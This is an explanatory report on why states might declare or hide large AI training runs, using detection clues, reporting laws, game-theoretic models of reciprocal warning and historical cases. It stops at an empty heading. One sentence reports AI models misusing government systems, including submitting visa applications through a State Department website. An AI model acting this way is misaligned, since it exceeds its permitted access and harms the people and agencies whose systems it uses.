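# Why states might disclose or conceal large-scale AI training, and how reciprocal warning affects that choice

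## What a state can hide or declare about AI training

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, from large amounts of data. Governments expect the most capable models to matter for military and economic power, so a state that trains one, or whose companies do, has to decide what to tell other states. It can announce the work, inform a rival government privately, stay vague, or hide it. Much of the disagreement over which option is best is about how the rival will react. A government that learns of or suspects a large project abroad may start a crash programme, impose sanctions, attempt sabotage or, in the extreme case, use force. Counter-mobilisation is a general term for these costly reactions.

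A declaration here is one state's statement to another that it plans a training run or has one under way. Concealment means hiding a run's existence, size, purpose or results.

### What a training run needs

A training run is one such computation, from raw data to finished model. Specialised chips process the data in batches and, after each batch, adjust the numbers inside the model so that it predicts slightly better. The computing power used, usually shortened to compute, is measured in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a leading model takes around 10^26 of them, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

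Ostrovsky's guide comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. Much of what outsiders know about the scale of training is based on Epoch AI's estimates. The largest training run in its records used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

The first thing a state can hide or declare is the chips it uses. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a frontier training run as thousands of high-performance chips working continuously for weeks or months, and the biggest runs now need many more chips than that. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Grok 4 took about 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so the unit can measure any mix of chips.

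So many chips draw a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs, which already drew more than 100 megawatts at the time, would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The chips also need buildings designed around them. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, requires $32 billion for construction and equipment, more land than 450 football pitches, about as much power as Seattle uses, and roughly two years of building. About 3,000 workers were on the site in July 2025.

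Much of the infrastructure for large-scale AI training is hard to hide. The chips are packed too closely for fans and air conditioning to cool them, so they need liquid cooling systems, whose large outdoor equipment shows clearly in satellite images. Construction brings in thousands of people from several firms, and vetting them all is difficult. Outsiders can learn a lot from such clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) combines satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips to estimate the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion.

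These traces reveal more about the site than about the training run, though. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute inside a finished data centre. Spending is a weak clue too. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions sums approaching $1 billion. Either figure is small beside the cost of Abilene, so a single run is much harder to spot in a budget than the building that houses it. The public map of sites is also incomplete. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, but it is harder to say whether they would find a run that a state had set out to hide.

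Where a training run begins and ends is also somewhat unclear. The final run follows experiments, dead ends and models that are never released. In the data Ostrovsky presents for three developers (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), final training accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute. A state that declared only the final run would therefore leave out most of the computation behind the model.

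### What there is to keep secret

During the Second World War the United States hid both the existence of the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, and the techniques for making the bomb. Epoch AI considers the common comparison with AI somewhat inapt, because the physical size of large AI projects makes them much harder to hide. The comparison is also misleading because AI projects could keep their methods secret without hiding their existence or achievements. If rivals knew which projects exist and roughly how capable their models are, a government could judge who is ahead, and by how much, without spies. If achievements are secret too, a government cannot tell whether it leads, and the cautious assumption is that the other side is at least level.

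Existence and methods are the two ends of a longer list, which also takes in a run's size, its results and its intended use.

Companies often keep the size of a training run secret even when they sell the model to the public. Epoch AI maintains a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and many of the entries are rough inferences. It estimated the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it also used a remark by Anthropic's chief executive about the cost of training. Disclosing one fact can therefore reveal another. When OpenAI published the total electric power of its data centres, Epoch AI could estimate the company's compute from that figure.

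The results of AI training can stay hidden for months. Delaney and Acharya describe how the major companies test and refine each new model in-house before release, and how the incentive to withhold it grows as models become useful for AI research. They give the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition in 2025. OpenAI announced the score immediately but withheld the model. A state could likewise tell a rival what its model has achieved without letting the rival examine the model.

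Intended use leaves the least physical evidence of the five. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or help attackers get in, and the building and the power line look the same in either case. A rival has to infer the purpose from who is paying, who gets access and what the state says.

The history of OpenAI's o1 suggests that announcing a result gives away part of the method, so a state may find it hard to disclose one and hide the other. Released in September 2024, o1 was the company's first "reasoning" model, which gains ability by doing more computation when it answers. Researchers had speculated that this would work, and OpenAI said little about how it had done it. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release settled the main open question of whether the approach could succeed at scale. Competitors then shifted effort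 to an approach they knew could work, and four months after o1's release the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

The case is suggestive, but it concerns a product that anyone could buy and study. Announcing only that a training run is about to start would reveal less. Arbel and Tokson also name technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. Those leads depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

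### From announcement to concealment

A public announcement reaches the rival, allies, markets and the state's own citizens at once. It can still be selective. A government might publish the location and budget of a national AI project but not its methods.

A state gives private notice to one other government. The notice could be as short as a starting date and an approximate amount of compute, and it stays out of the press unless somebody leaks it. In reciprocal warning, each state gives such notice in advance on condition that the other does the same. An incident warning is notice that something has gone wrong with an AI system, and a state may have to give one even when it has no new training run planned.

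A state using deliberate ambiguity reveals the general nature of its work but withholds the details. Company statements about DeepSeek's V4 model illustrate how this can look, though their vagueness may well have been accidental. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it described the model as optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its systems would support it. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not specify which stages of training had used its hardware. It could have been pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text, or the lighter work that follows. The difference matters to American officials trying to judge how far China can go without American chips.

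Full concealment is the hardest option for a state, because it has to hide the training run's existence as well as its details. Data centres are so visible that the state would probably have to either disguise one or place the secret work inside one known for ordinary business.

A state that says nothing about its AI training usually creates ambiguity, because satellite images and building permits are available whatever it does, and a rival will use them to estimate the scale of that training. States can also change position over time. For example, a state can hide a training run while it lasts and then announce the result, roughly as companies already do.

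### How the choice reaches companies

Companies do most frontier training. The five largest developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and some of them mainly rent their compute. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute. People at the developer, the chip owner and their contractors therefore know about a large run before any official does.

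A government in this position can declare only the training it knows about, and Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind" about the models inside private laboratories. The government also cannot easily silence firms that need to win customers and reassure investors. It has to work through law, classification, or pressure.

Classification has begun to affect commercial AI models in the United States. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to conduct cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".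 Officials may therefore hold classified knowledge about what a company's product can do, although the order does not make the models themselves secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutional machinery.

Pressure is harder to document because it is often called cooperation. In July 2026, while officials were still working out the details of the review, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions. At the end of September, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported as voluntary. Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused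 government systems, in one case by submitting visa applications through a State Department website, the White House task force on AI told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. Officials were pushing for disclosure in this case, but they could use the same influence to ask a company to delay or drop an announcement.

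### Who must report training, and to whom

The European Union has a compute-based reporting duty in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for compliance staff. Grok 4's training used about fifty times that amount. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

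The second condition can require notice before the run has finished. The reason, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute at the outset. A provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission discovers a model that the provider failed to report, it may classify the model itself. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman.

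The United States had a comparable rule for a little over a year. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training above an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. According to the Mercatus Center, the rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. In January 2024, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies were about to begin submitting these reports. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

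The order of June 2026 did not restore the duty. It offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. The October demand covers incidents, not planned training. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes companies disclose how they manage risks and the evidence behind their practices, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes the three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed going further by requiring firms to tell Washington how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require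 firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

All these duties require companies to report to governments. None obliges the United States or China to tell the other about a training run, and the channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is for AI incidents. Domestic reporting still affects what a state can declare. The 2023 rule would have given American officials advance notice of the largest runs, and they could have shared some of that information. They now depend on what companies choose to tell them. The European rule also gives other governments a little information, because the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, though it must protect trade secrets when doing so.

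## The choice as a calculation

A government need not tell a rival about a training run, so one that does presumably expects to gain by it. A small model can show what that expectation depends on. The model's numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured the real quantities. It may still indicate whether increasing each quantity favors disclosure or concealment in real cases, and how easily a different guess changes the answer.

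### One state's choice

A state is about to begin a large training run and can either declare it to a rival or conceal it. The finished AI model is worth the same either way, so its value drops out of the comparison. Five quantities remain:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from a head start that the rival does not detect | 10 |
| p | Detection probability: the chance that the rival discovers a concealed run before it finishes | 0.3 |
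| E | Cost to the state of the rival's emergency reaction to a discovered secret | 20 |
| M | Cost to the state of the rival's reaction to a declared run | 3 |
| B | Benefit of openness, such as reassured allies | 1 |

E and M are both losses from counter-mobilisation. E is much larger than M if we assume that a government that discovers a secret project fears the worst and reacts hastily.

A state that conceals gains G if the run stays hidden, which happens with probability 1 − p, and loses E if the rival finds it. A state that declares gets B − M. On average, concealment therefore pays when

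(1 − p)G − pE > B − M.

With the numbers above, concealment yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and declaration yields 1 − 3 = −2, so the state conceals. But concealment carries a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20, and a cautious government might declare instead to avoid that risk, even though concealment is better on average.

Declaring and concealing break even at p = (G + M − B)/(G + E) = 12/30 = 0.40. If the rival would find more than 40% of concealed runs in time, the state does better to declare. Whether real intelligence services could find that many is an empirical question. The break-even point rises with the value of the head start. If the head start promised something close to a decisive lead (an advantage in AI large and lasting enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals) and G were 40, the break-even point would rise to 0.70.

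In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives a similar condition in words. Daley considers reciprocal warning plausibly desirable if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the possible costs of emergency counter-mobilisation exceed the benefits of concealment. The last condition holds in the example, where E is twice G, but the state still conceals because it suffers E only if its secret is discovered. At a detection probability of 0.3, E would have to exceed 30, three times the head start, for fear of the emergency reaction alone to make the state declare.

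### The value of being warned

So far the state has received nothing in return for its declaration. Let W be the value of being warned of the rival's runs, for instance because it gives the state time to prepare. If only states that declare receive warnings, declaration yields B + W − M. With W = 4, declaration yields 2 and concealment yields 1, and the break-even detection probability falls from 0.40 to 8/30, or about 0.27.

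A state that is well ahead may learn little from hearing that its rival is about to train a model like one it already has. With W = 1, declaring yields −1 and the leader still conceals. It is willing to declare only if W is at least 3. Daley similarly concludes that a state whose lead is large enough to be durable and decisive has no incentive to take part, because warning weakens its advantage.

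The follower could try to compensate the leader for joining, but in this example it gains too little to cover the leader's loss. Compared with mutual concealment, mutual declaration leaves the leader worse off by 2 and a follower with W = 4 better off by only 1. An exchange in kind might still work if each side makes a concession that is minor for itself and valuable to the other. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact of this sort, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries.

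### When both states choose

A state that promises to warn only those who warn in return cannot withhold its warning from a cheat it has not detected, and concealment is meant to prevent detection. Suppose both states decide at the same time, each with W = 4. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff.

| | Second state declares | Second state conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **First state declares** | 2, 2 | −2, 5 |
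| **First state conceals** | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

A state that conceals while the other declares gets 5, which is the usual 1 from concealment plus 4 from the warning the other state sent in good faith. The state that declares alone gets −2, because it bears the reaction to its declaration and receives no warning in return.

Each state does better by concealing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 2 if the other declares, and 1 rather than −2 if the other conceals. Both therefore conceal and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both declared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects questioned separately.

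The value of a warning, W, has no effect on the temptation to cheat within a single round. A state that conceals still receives the other's warning, so concealing is worth 3 more than declaring whether W is 4 or 40. The temptation depends on the probability of detection. Above 0.40, each state prefers to declare even if the other conceals. Below about 0.27, both states do better if both conceal than if both declare, so a deal would not help. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma exists only between those two probabilities.

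Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a comparable figure from a more elaborate model, in which two countries agree to pause AI development and either may secretly advance. Compliance by both is worth 2.5 to each, before the cost of monitoring, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own programme and the value of cheating falls to 1.0. A detection probability of about 32% is enough to make cheating no better than complying, compared with the break-even of 0.40 in the small model. At that threshold, a country that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. In Gan's example, too, the values of survival and control are illustrative.

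### Repeated rounds

States train one large model after another, so a state that cheats now may lose its rival's warnings later. How much this loss matters to the state depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight it gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. A state with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next round as much as a payoff of 9 now.

The simplest threat is what game theorists call a grim trigger. Both states declare every run until one discovers that the other has concealed a run, and from then on both conceal for ever. No harsher threat is possible in the model, because a state can always secure a payoff of 1 by concealing.

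Suppose first that every breach comes to light after the round, perhaps because the state eventually uses or releases the model it trained in secret. A state that always declares gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Declaring is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/4.

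Now suppose that a breach comes to light only if the rival catches the run while it is under way, with probability p, and otherwise stays secret for good. After an undetected breach the arrangement carries on as before and is worth 2 a round. The condition becomes

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2]/(1 − δ),

and therefore δ ≥ 3/(3 + p). At p = 0.3 the discount factor must be at least 0.91. The 3 in the formula is the extra gain from cheating in one round (5 − 2), and p multiplies the loss per round once the arrangement has broken down (2 − 1). Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a general condition for trigger arrangements that gives the same threshold with these payoffs. Dasdan also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

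A discount factor is easier to judge as a length of time. If states discount the future only because the arrangement may end, a δ of 3/4 means they expect it to last four rounds on average, and a δ of 0.91 means about eleven. With one round every six months, that is two years for the first and five and a half for the second. Few governments can be confident about the state of AI five years ahead.

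The threshold is also very sensitive to p, because better detection both lowers the average gain from cheating and makes punishment more likely. If p rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the required discount factor drops from 0.91 to about 0.63. Raising W, which had no effect in a single round, also lowers the threshold, because a state that cheats now risks losing more valuable warnings later. With W = 6 and p = 0.30, the threshold is about 0.77.

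Repetition doesn't sustain cooperation if both states know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending avoids this problem, but a state that expects a decisive lead within a round or two still has little to lose by cheating.

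Slow discovery can undermine a mutual slowdown as much as a low chance of discovery. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag. At intermediate levels of risk, a mutual slowdown survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. If the lag is longer, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

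### RAND's model of the race

The best-known model of this kind for AI is about speed rather than secrecy, the subject of the small model. In this RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risks. The first to reach AGI receives A. The other receives A′, which is called B in the RAND model but renamed here because B already stands for the benefit of openness.

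If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both face a harm, c, which stands for dangers such as misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or conflict between great powers.

Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − A′) on average, and it brings c upon itself. If the rival is already accelerating, c is coming anyway and a country that accelerates merely improves its odds. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

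(0.5 − x)(A − A′) > c.

If the first-mover advantage is 60, an invented figure, and x = 0.3, the dividing line is c = 12. When c is above 12, the model becomes a coordination game. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country wants to accelerate first, but mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries have to coordinate on the better outcome.

Raising the shared danger thus changes the kind of game in RAND's model. The small model has no such danger. Its costs come from the rival's reaction and fall on one state, and a state can escape E by hiding well, but not c. In the small model, concealing is also worth 3 more than declaring, whatever the rival does. Because this difference doesn't depend on the rival's choice, changing the numbers in the table of symbols cannot produce a coordination game.

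A harsher reaction to betrayal could make mutual declaration stable. Suppose a state caught concealing loses 20, as before, if its rival was also concealing, but 40 if the rival had declared its runs in good faith. Concealing while the rival declares then yields 7 − 12 + 4 = −1, which is worse than the 2 from declaring. Both declaring and both concealing are now stable, and a state prefers to declare if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence already has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. They think verification can be far from perfect, because it only has to raise each side's trust to some level short of certainty. Their argument depends on both governments believing that the race is extremely dangerous. A government that thinks mainly about the prize still faces the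 prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. A grim trigger can then sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the interim returns are higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. The chance that the race continues plays the same role as δ in the small model. They stress that punishment works only if countries can detect defection, and their trigger assumes that each can see the other accelerate. In the small model, making detection uncertain raises the required patience from 3/4 to 0.91.

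Repeated play may not make cooperation more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse when added to the model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time.

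### What the small model leaves out

The small model's largest omission is what each state believes about the other. It assumes that both know every number in the table, including each other's payoffs. In practice, M depends on what the rival thinks the training run is for, and a declaration that reassures one government could alarm another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) builds this uncertainty into a set of signalling games. One state is about to gain a decisive lead and knows privately whether it would use that lead against the other's sovereignty. The other sees only a signal, such as a costly commitment, and must decide whether to attack first. The small model also omits the possibility that a warning teaches the rival something or, as the title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) suggests, speeds it up.

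Beliefs can reverse the effect of better monitoring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each suspect the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon see whether its rival has stopped would rather wait for proof than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. The small model doesn't capture this reversal, because in that model more detection always favours declaration.

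The calculation leaves out two kinds of accident. A failed AI system could harm both states, as in RAND's c, and a state could wrongly conclude that its rival has cheated. Under a grim trigger, even fairly rare false alarms can remove the incentive to stay honest. Let f be the total chance per round that a false alarm on either side ends the arrangement when both states are honest, and let p still be the chance that a breach ends it. The required discount factor becomes 3/(3 + p − 4f). With p = 0.3, no discount factor is high enough to sustain honesty if the false-alarm rate exceeds 7.5%. Suspending warnings only temporarily would lose less after a mistake, but it would also deter cheating less.

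The model's rounds are identical, but with AI they are unlikely to be. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the time a follower needs to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. Deterring a secret advance takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties.

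Third states complicate the bargain because a declaration covers only the states that make it. If a third country trains in secret, the two partners still face surprises, and if a warning leaks, a country that gave nothing in return benefits from it. It is also harder to tell which state is behind a suspicious data centre. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) analyses a many-party prisoner's dilemma in which members cannot be certain whether others have cheated. It finds that sufficiently patient members can still cooperate if they all see the same imperfect evidence, and it relies on a central monitor to provide that evidence. An AI arrangement with more than two members would probably need an equivalent source of shared evidence.

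Finally, the model allows only full declaration or full concealment, but a state could declare its final training run and leave out the experiments behind it. It would then receive warnings while keeping part of its head start, and its rival might struggle to call the omission a breach. A fuller declaration is more useful to the rival but reveals more secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this loss of secrecy central to their explanation of why arms control is rare. Gan leaves it out and counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. The small model would have to include the loss in M, which would then rise with every detail the state disclosed.

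## The case for concealment

A state that declares a training run gives its rival time to mobilise against it while the outcome is still open. Concealing the run delays the rival's reaction, perhaps until the model is finished and the rival can no longer stop it.

The small model may understate this motive. It sets the loss from the rival's reaction to a declared run at 3, which assumes that the rival more or less tolerates the run. If the rival reacted to a declared run as harshly as to a discovered secret one, the loss would be 20, and the break-even detection probability would rise from 0.40 to about 0.97. The state would then conceal its run unless the rival could find nearly every hidden run.

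### Hidden arming and preventive war

Political scientists have studied the same problem with weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that could make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power, and a rival that could start a preventive war to stop it. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the state doesn't arm for fear of an attack and the rival then has no reason to attack.

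This peace suits the rival better than the state, which stays as weak as before. If the state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. In a reply to the article, posted on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake explains that this is possible because an investment improves a state's chances in war only after a delay, and the rival has to attack during that delay to prevent the shift. With AI, the delay would be the weeks or months of training plus the time needed to put the model to use.

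The rival understands the temptation too, so it may strike without conclusive evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the state has a secret project, and that it would detect a real project 30% of the time. If it looks and finds nothing, the chance of a secret project falls only to 41%. Suppose a completed project would leave the rival 100 units worse off, while a strike would always work but leave it 30 units worse off. Striking prevents an average loss of 41 units, which is more than 30, so the rival strikes despite a 59% chance that the state is hiding nothing. If it could detect 90% of real projects, finding nothing would reduce the chance of a secret project to 9%, and the rival would not strike.

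A low detection probability therefore helps a state hide, but it also gives the rival less reassurance when it finds nothing. In the small model, the rival has an emergency reaction only if it discovers the state's run. Suppose it sometimes reacts just as harshly when it has found nothing, but never does so to a state that declares. At a detection probability of 0.3, concealment is then no longer the better choice once the chance of such a reaction exceeds one in seven.

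Lake says the cost and effectiveness of war matter, along with the rival's uncertainty. In the example above, a strike that worked only half the time would save about 20, less than its cost of 30. Better weapons for preventive attack can therefore put innocent states at greater risk. In the usual illustration, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it suspected hidden weapons programmes, which inspectors later concluded Iraq had ended in the 1990s.

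War between the United States and China would be far more destructive than the invasion of Iraq, but a rival has other ways to attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists concealing facilities among the measures that could persuade a rival that an attack would fail. Mueller also warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination might remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. This strengthens the case for hiding a project's location. But Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, and they may assume the worst about a hidden site.

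### The Manhattan Project and Soviet biological weapons

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and kept it secret from the public until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. More than 100,000 people worked on it at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. The project was much less secret from the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov became suspicious in 1942 because American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953.

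The project's secrecy failed to protect its methods, but it may have delayed the Soviet reaction. Stalin knew of the American work well before Hiroshima, yet the Soviet project remained small until late August 1945, when he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The war with Germany had left few resources for a larger project earlier, but a spy's report may also move a government less than a public demonstration.

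The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty came into force in 1975 without any system of inspections. The Soviet government expanded its programme in the same decade, much of it through Biopreparat, which outwardly made civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

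This case is more encouraging for advocates of concealment. The programme survived for about fourteen years under a treaty that banned it, and even a fatal accident did not fully expose it. An AI project could also copy the programme's disguise as civilian industry by training inside a data centre known for ordinary business. The Soviet Union's gains are less clear, because it never used the weapons against the West and couldn't use them to deter an enemy that didn't know about them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

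### Chips obtained around export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese developer that has obtained such chips despite the restrictions has a further reason for secrecy, because even a brief declaration could reveal that it has them. Suppose China declared a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that speed, so the run would need about 145,000 H100-equivalents. If American officials believed the developer had legally acquired only half that many, they would start looking for the rest.

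Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, collects the main allegations about hidden chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, and the evidence behind its examples varies in strength. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. The accusation is formal and specific, but it is not a conviction. The paper also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

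The third example involves a gap in American export law, which covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper. A company using this route conceals little from the owner of the data centre, and the *Financial Times* report suggests that journalists can learn about it too.

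The best-known surprise in chip-making came in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without disclosing who had made its processor. Outsiders identified the chip only after the phone was on sale, when the Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Many American officials had expected export controls to prevent China from producing such a chip in large numbers.

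In all these cases, companies allegedly hid the source of their chips or used chips beyond the reach of the controls. None involves a government hiding a frontier training run from another government. Developers using Chinese-made chips also do not have the same reason to hide them. The Horinger data centre, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, is large enough to be seen in satellite images, although Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its capacity at just 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

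### What secrecy protects from theft

Rivals can copy part of a better model's ability without breaking into the building that houses it, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models.

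Distillation gives a state a good reason to withhold a finished model, but a weaker reason to hide that it is training one. A rival cannot distil a model from a declaration of the training run's start date and approximate compute, though its spies might use that information to decide when, and perhaps where, to increase their efforts. Fuchs could steal the bomb's design because he worked inside the project, and AI researchers also know valuable methods. A state can guard against such theft by vetting staff and limiting what each of them knows, whether or not it announces the project.

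### How long a head start lasts

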